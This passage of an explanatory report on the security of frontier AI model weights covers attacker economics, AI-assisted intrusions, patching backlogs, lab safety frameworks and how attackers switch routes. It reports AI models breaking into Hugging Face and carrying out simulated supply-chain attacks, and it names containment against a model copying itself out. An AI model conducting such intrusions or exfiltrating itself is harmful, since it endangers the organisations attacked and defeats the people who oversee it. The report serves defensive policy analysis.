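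AI saved attackers labour but did not obviously make their attacks more successful. Phishing made up 44% of the entry methods for which attackers sought AI help, yet its share of breaches in Verizon's data has barely changed in recent years. Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames most successful intrusions on human and organisational failures.

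All of these figures predate the summer of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what attackers can do with current models. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in hours, a job that might usually have taken weeks. In September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulation. A simulation can show that a model can complete the steps, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would fare against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

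In the invented example, cheaper labour alone would not change which route has the highest expected gain. If AI halved the cost of the two technical routes, the expected gain would rise to $13 million for the supplier attack and $21.5 million for the break-in, still below the insider's $26 million. But if AI raised the break-in's chance of success from 25% to 35%, its expected gain would be $30 million, more than the insider's. Cheaper labour would matter more if it let the attacker make many more attempts. Faster attacks could also reduce the chance of discovery, because defenders would have less time to react.

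AI probably helps less with persuading an employee to betray a colleague's trust, though it could help a recruiter find someone vulnerable. One contributor to Verizon's report monitors almost 270,000 work computers and found that about one employee in 500 had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would have about ten employees an outsider might blackmail. Verizon thinks recent technology and the amount of personal information available have made such leverage much easier to get.

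Defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws before attackers do, but they still have to fix what they find. In 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before, and the median fix took 43 days. Verizon found that even the best performers dealt with only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw on average a week before a fix exists.

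A tool that finds more flaws could therefore lengthen the repair backlog without making anyone safer. A frontier lab is better placed than most companies because it can repair its own software without waiting for a supplier. It still depends on others to fix their products, and has to install the fixes when they arrive.

Evidence that AI helps defenders as much as attackers is thin. Mandiant calls AI a "force multiplier" for security teams, but it has an interest in saying so because it advises clients on using AI for defence. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research into AI that writes more secure code fifth among their priorities, which suggests they see promise in it but don't consider the problem solved. Gekker and colleagues also warn that AI-generated code can spread vulnerable software faster.

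AI tools also create suppliers that a company may not know about. Verizon reports that 67% of employees who use AI services on work devices do so through accounts their employer doesn't control. Source code was the type of data they most often sent to outside AI tools against company policy, and 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents. Staff at a frontier lab can use its own models, so the problem may be smaller there. But an employee at one of the lab's suppliers could paste its code into a chatbot, and a thief could then steal the code from a company the lab has never dealt with.

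### What the labs have promised to stop

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage the worst risks from their models. One element is containment, meaning security controls to prevent anyone from stealing a model and to prevent the model from copying itself out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria covering all aspects of risk management.

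Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, while the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so they don't show whose weights are safest. The reviewers also used a demanding standard that one of them had helped write, modelled on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some of the companies' frameworks may have changed a good deal since.

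A company's promise to prevent model theft covers all four routes in principle, but it is hard to hold the company to that promise without knowing which attackers it means to stop. Anthropic has at least said that its May 2025 protections for Claude Opus 4 were aimed at attackers other than states.

If a commitment excludes states, it is unclear whether it covers the insider route. When a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer, the theft is the work of both an employee and a state. The lab may not know whether a state was involved until long afterwards, if at all. In Ding's case, a jury and a judge disagreed about whether he had meant to benefit a foreign government. A commitment would be easier to check if it described what an employee should be unable to do alone, whoever he was working for.

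Labs have good reasons not to promise protection from states. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can deal with these threats alone. They want governments to share classified warnings with the labs and help pay for security measures the companies can't justify commercially. A lab that openly says it can't stop a major intelligence service gives the government a reason to help, whereas a vague promise of strong security may lead officials to think no help is needed.

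Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development. Several judged their risks relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

The law may give companies a reason to stay vague about their controls. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators have something definite to check if a company promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, but not if it promises only "appropriate" controls. The European Union's code of practice partly avoids this problem by setting some requirements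 itself, including protection against insiders.

### Whether attackers switch routes

In the invented example, improved checks on employees led the state to choose a break-in instead. This helped the lab only a little, reducing the state's best expected gain from $26 million to $20 million. Making the insider route even harder would not have reduced this attacker's expected gain any further. Closing a route helps most when the attacker's next best route offers a much lower expected gain.

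Some evidence suggests that real attackers do switch. Kutscher reports that as automatic filters improved, attackers turned from email phishing to phone calls, and email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. It had been 14% a year earlier. But Verizon, with a much larger sample, found phishing steady at 16%. The switch may have been limited to the kinds of attackers that Mandiant's clients face, or the two companies may be counting different things.

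Attackers who switched from email to the phone may have found a more effective method. In simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff, the median success rate was 40% higher for phone calls and text messages than for email, according to Verizon, though the figure comes from a small number of campaigns. A call takes more of an attacker's time than an email, so blocking email still slows attackers down. It will slow them less if AI can make convincing calls.

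Stronger logins can also push attackers toward a lab's suppliers. Kutscher reports that some attackers now get around a second identity check by breaking into a software vendor and stealing the tokens that connect its product to its customers' accounts. A lab that improves its own logins should therefore expect more such attempts and limit what each supplier's token can open.

How an attacker responds to better security depends on why he chose the target. A criminal looking for credentials to sell will probably move on to an easier company, so almost any improvement helps a lab against him. A state that wants a particular lab's methods can't get them from another victim, so it has to find another route into that lab or give up. Figures on ordinary crime will therefore overstate how much closing a single route protects a lab against a state.

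Defenders also tend to fix only the weakness that attackers last used. After well-publicised thefts from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses, only 14% of organisations had a Snowflake administrator account without a second login check. On cloud services that supply general computing power, the figure was 37%, according to Verizon. An attacker shut out of one supplier could often use the same method at another.
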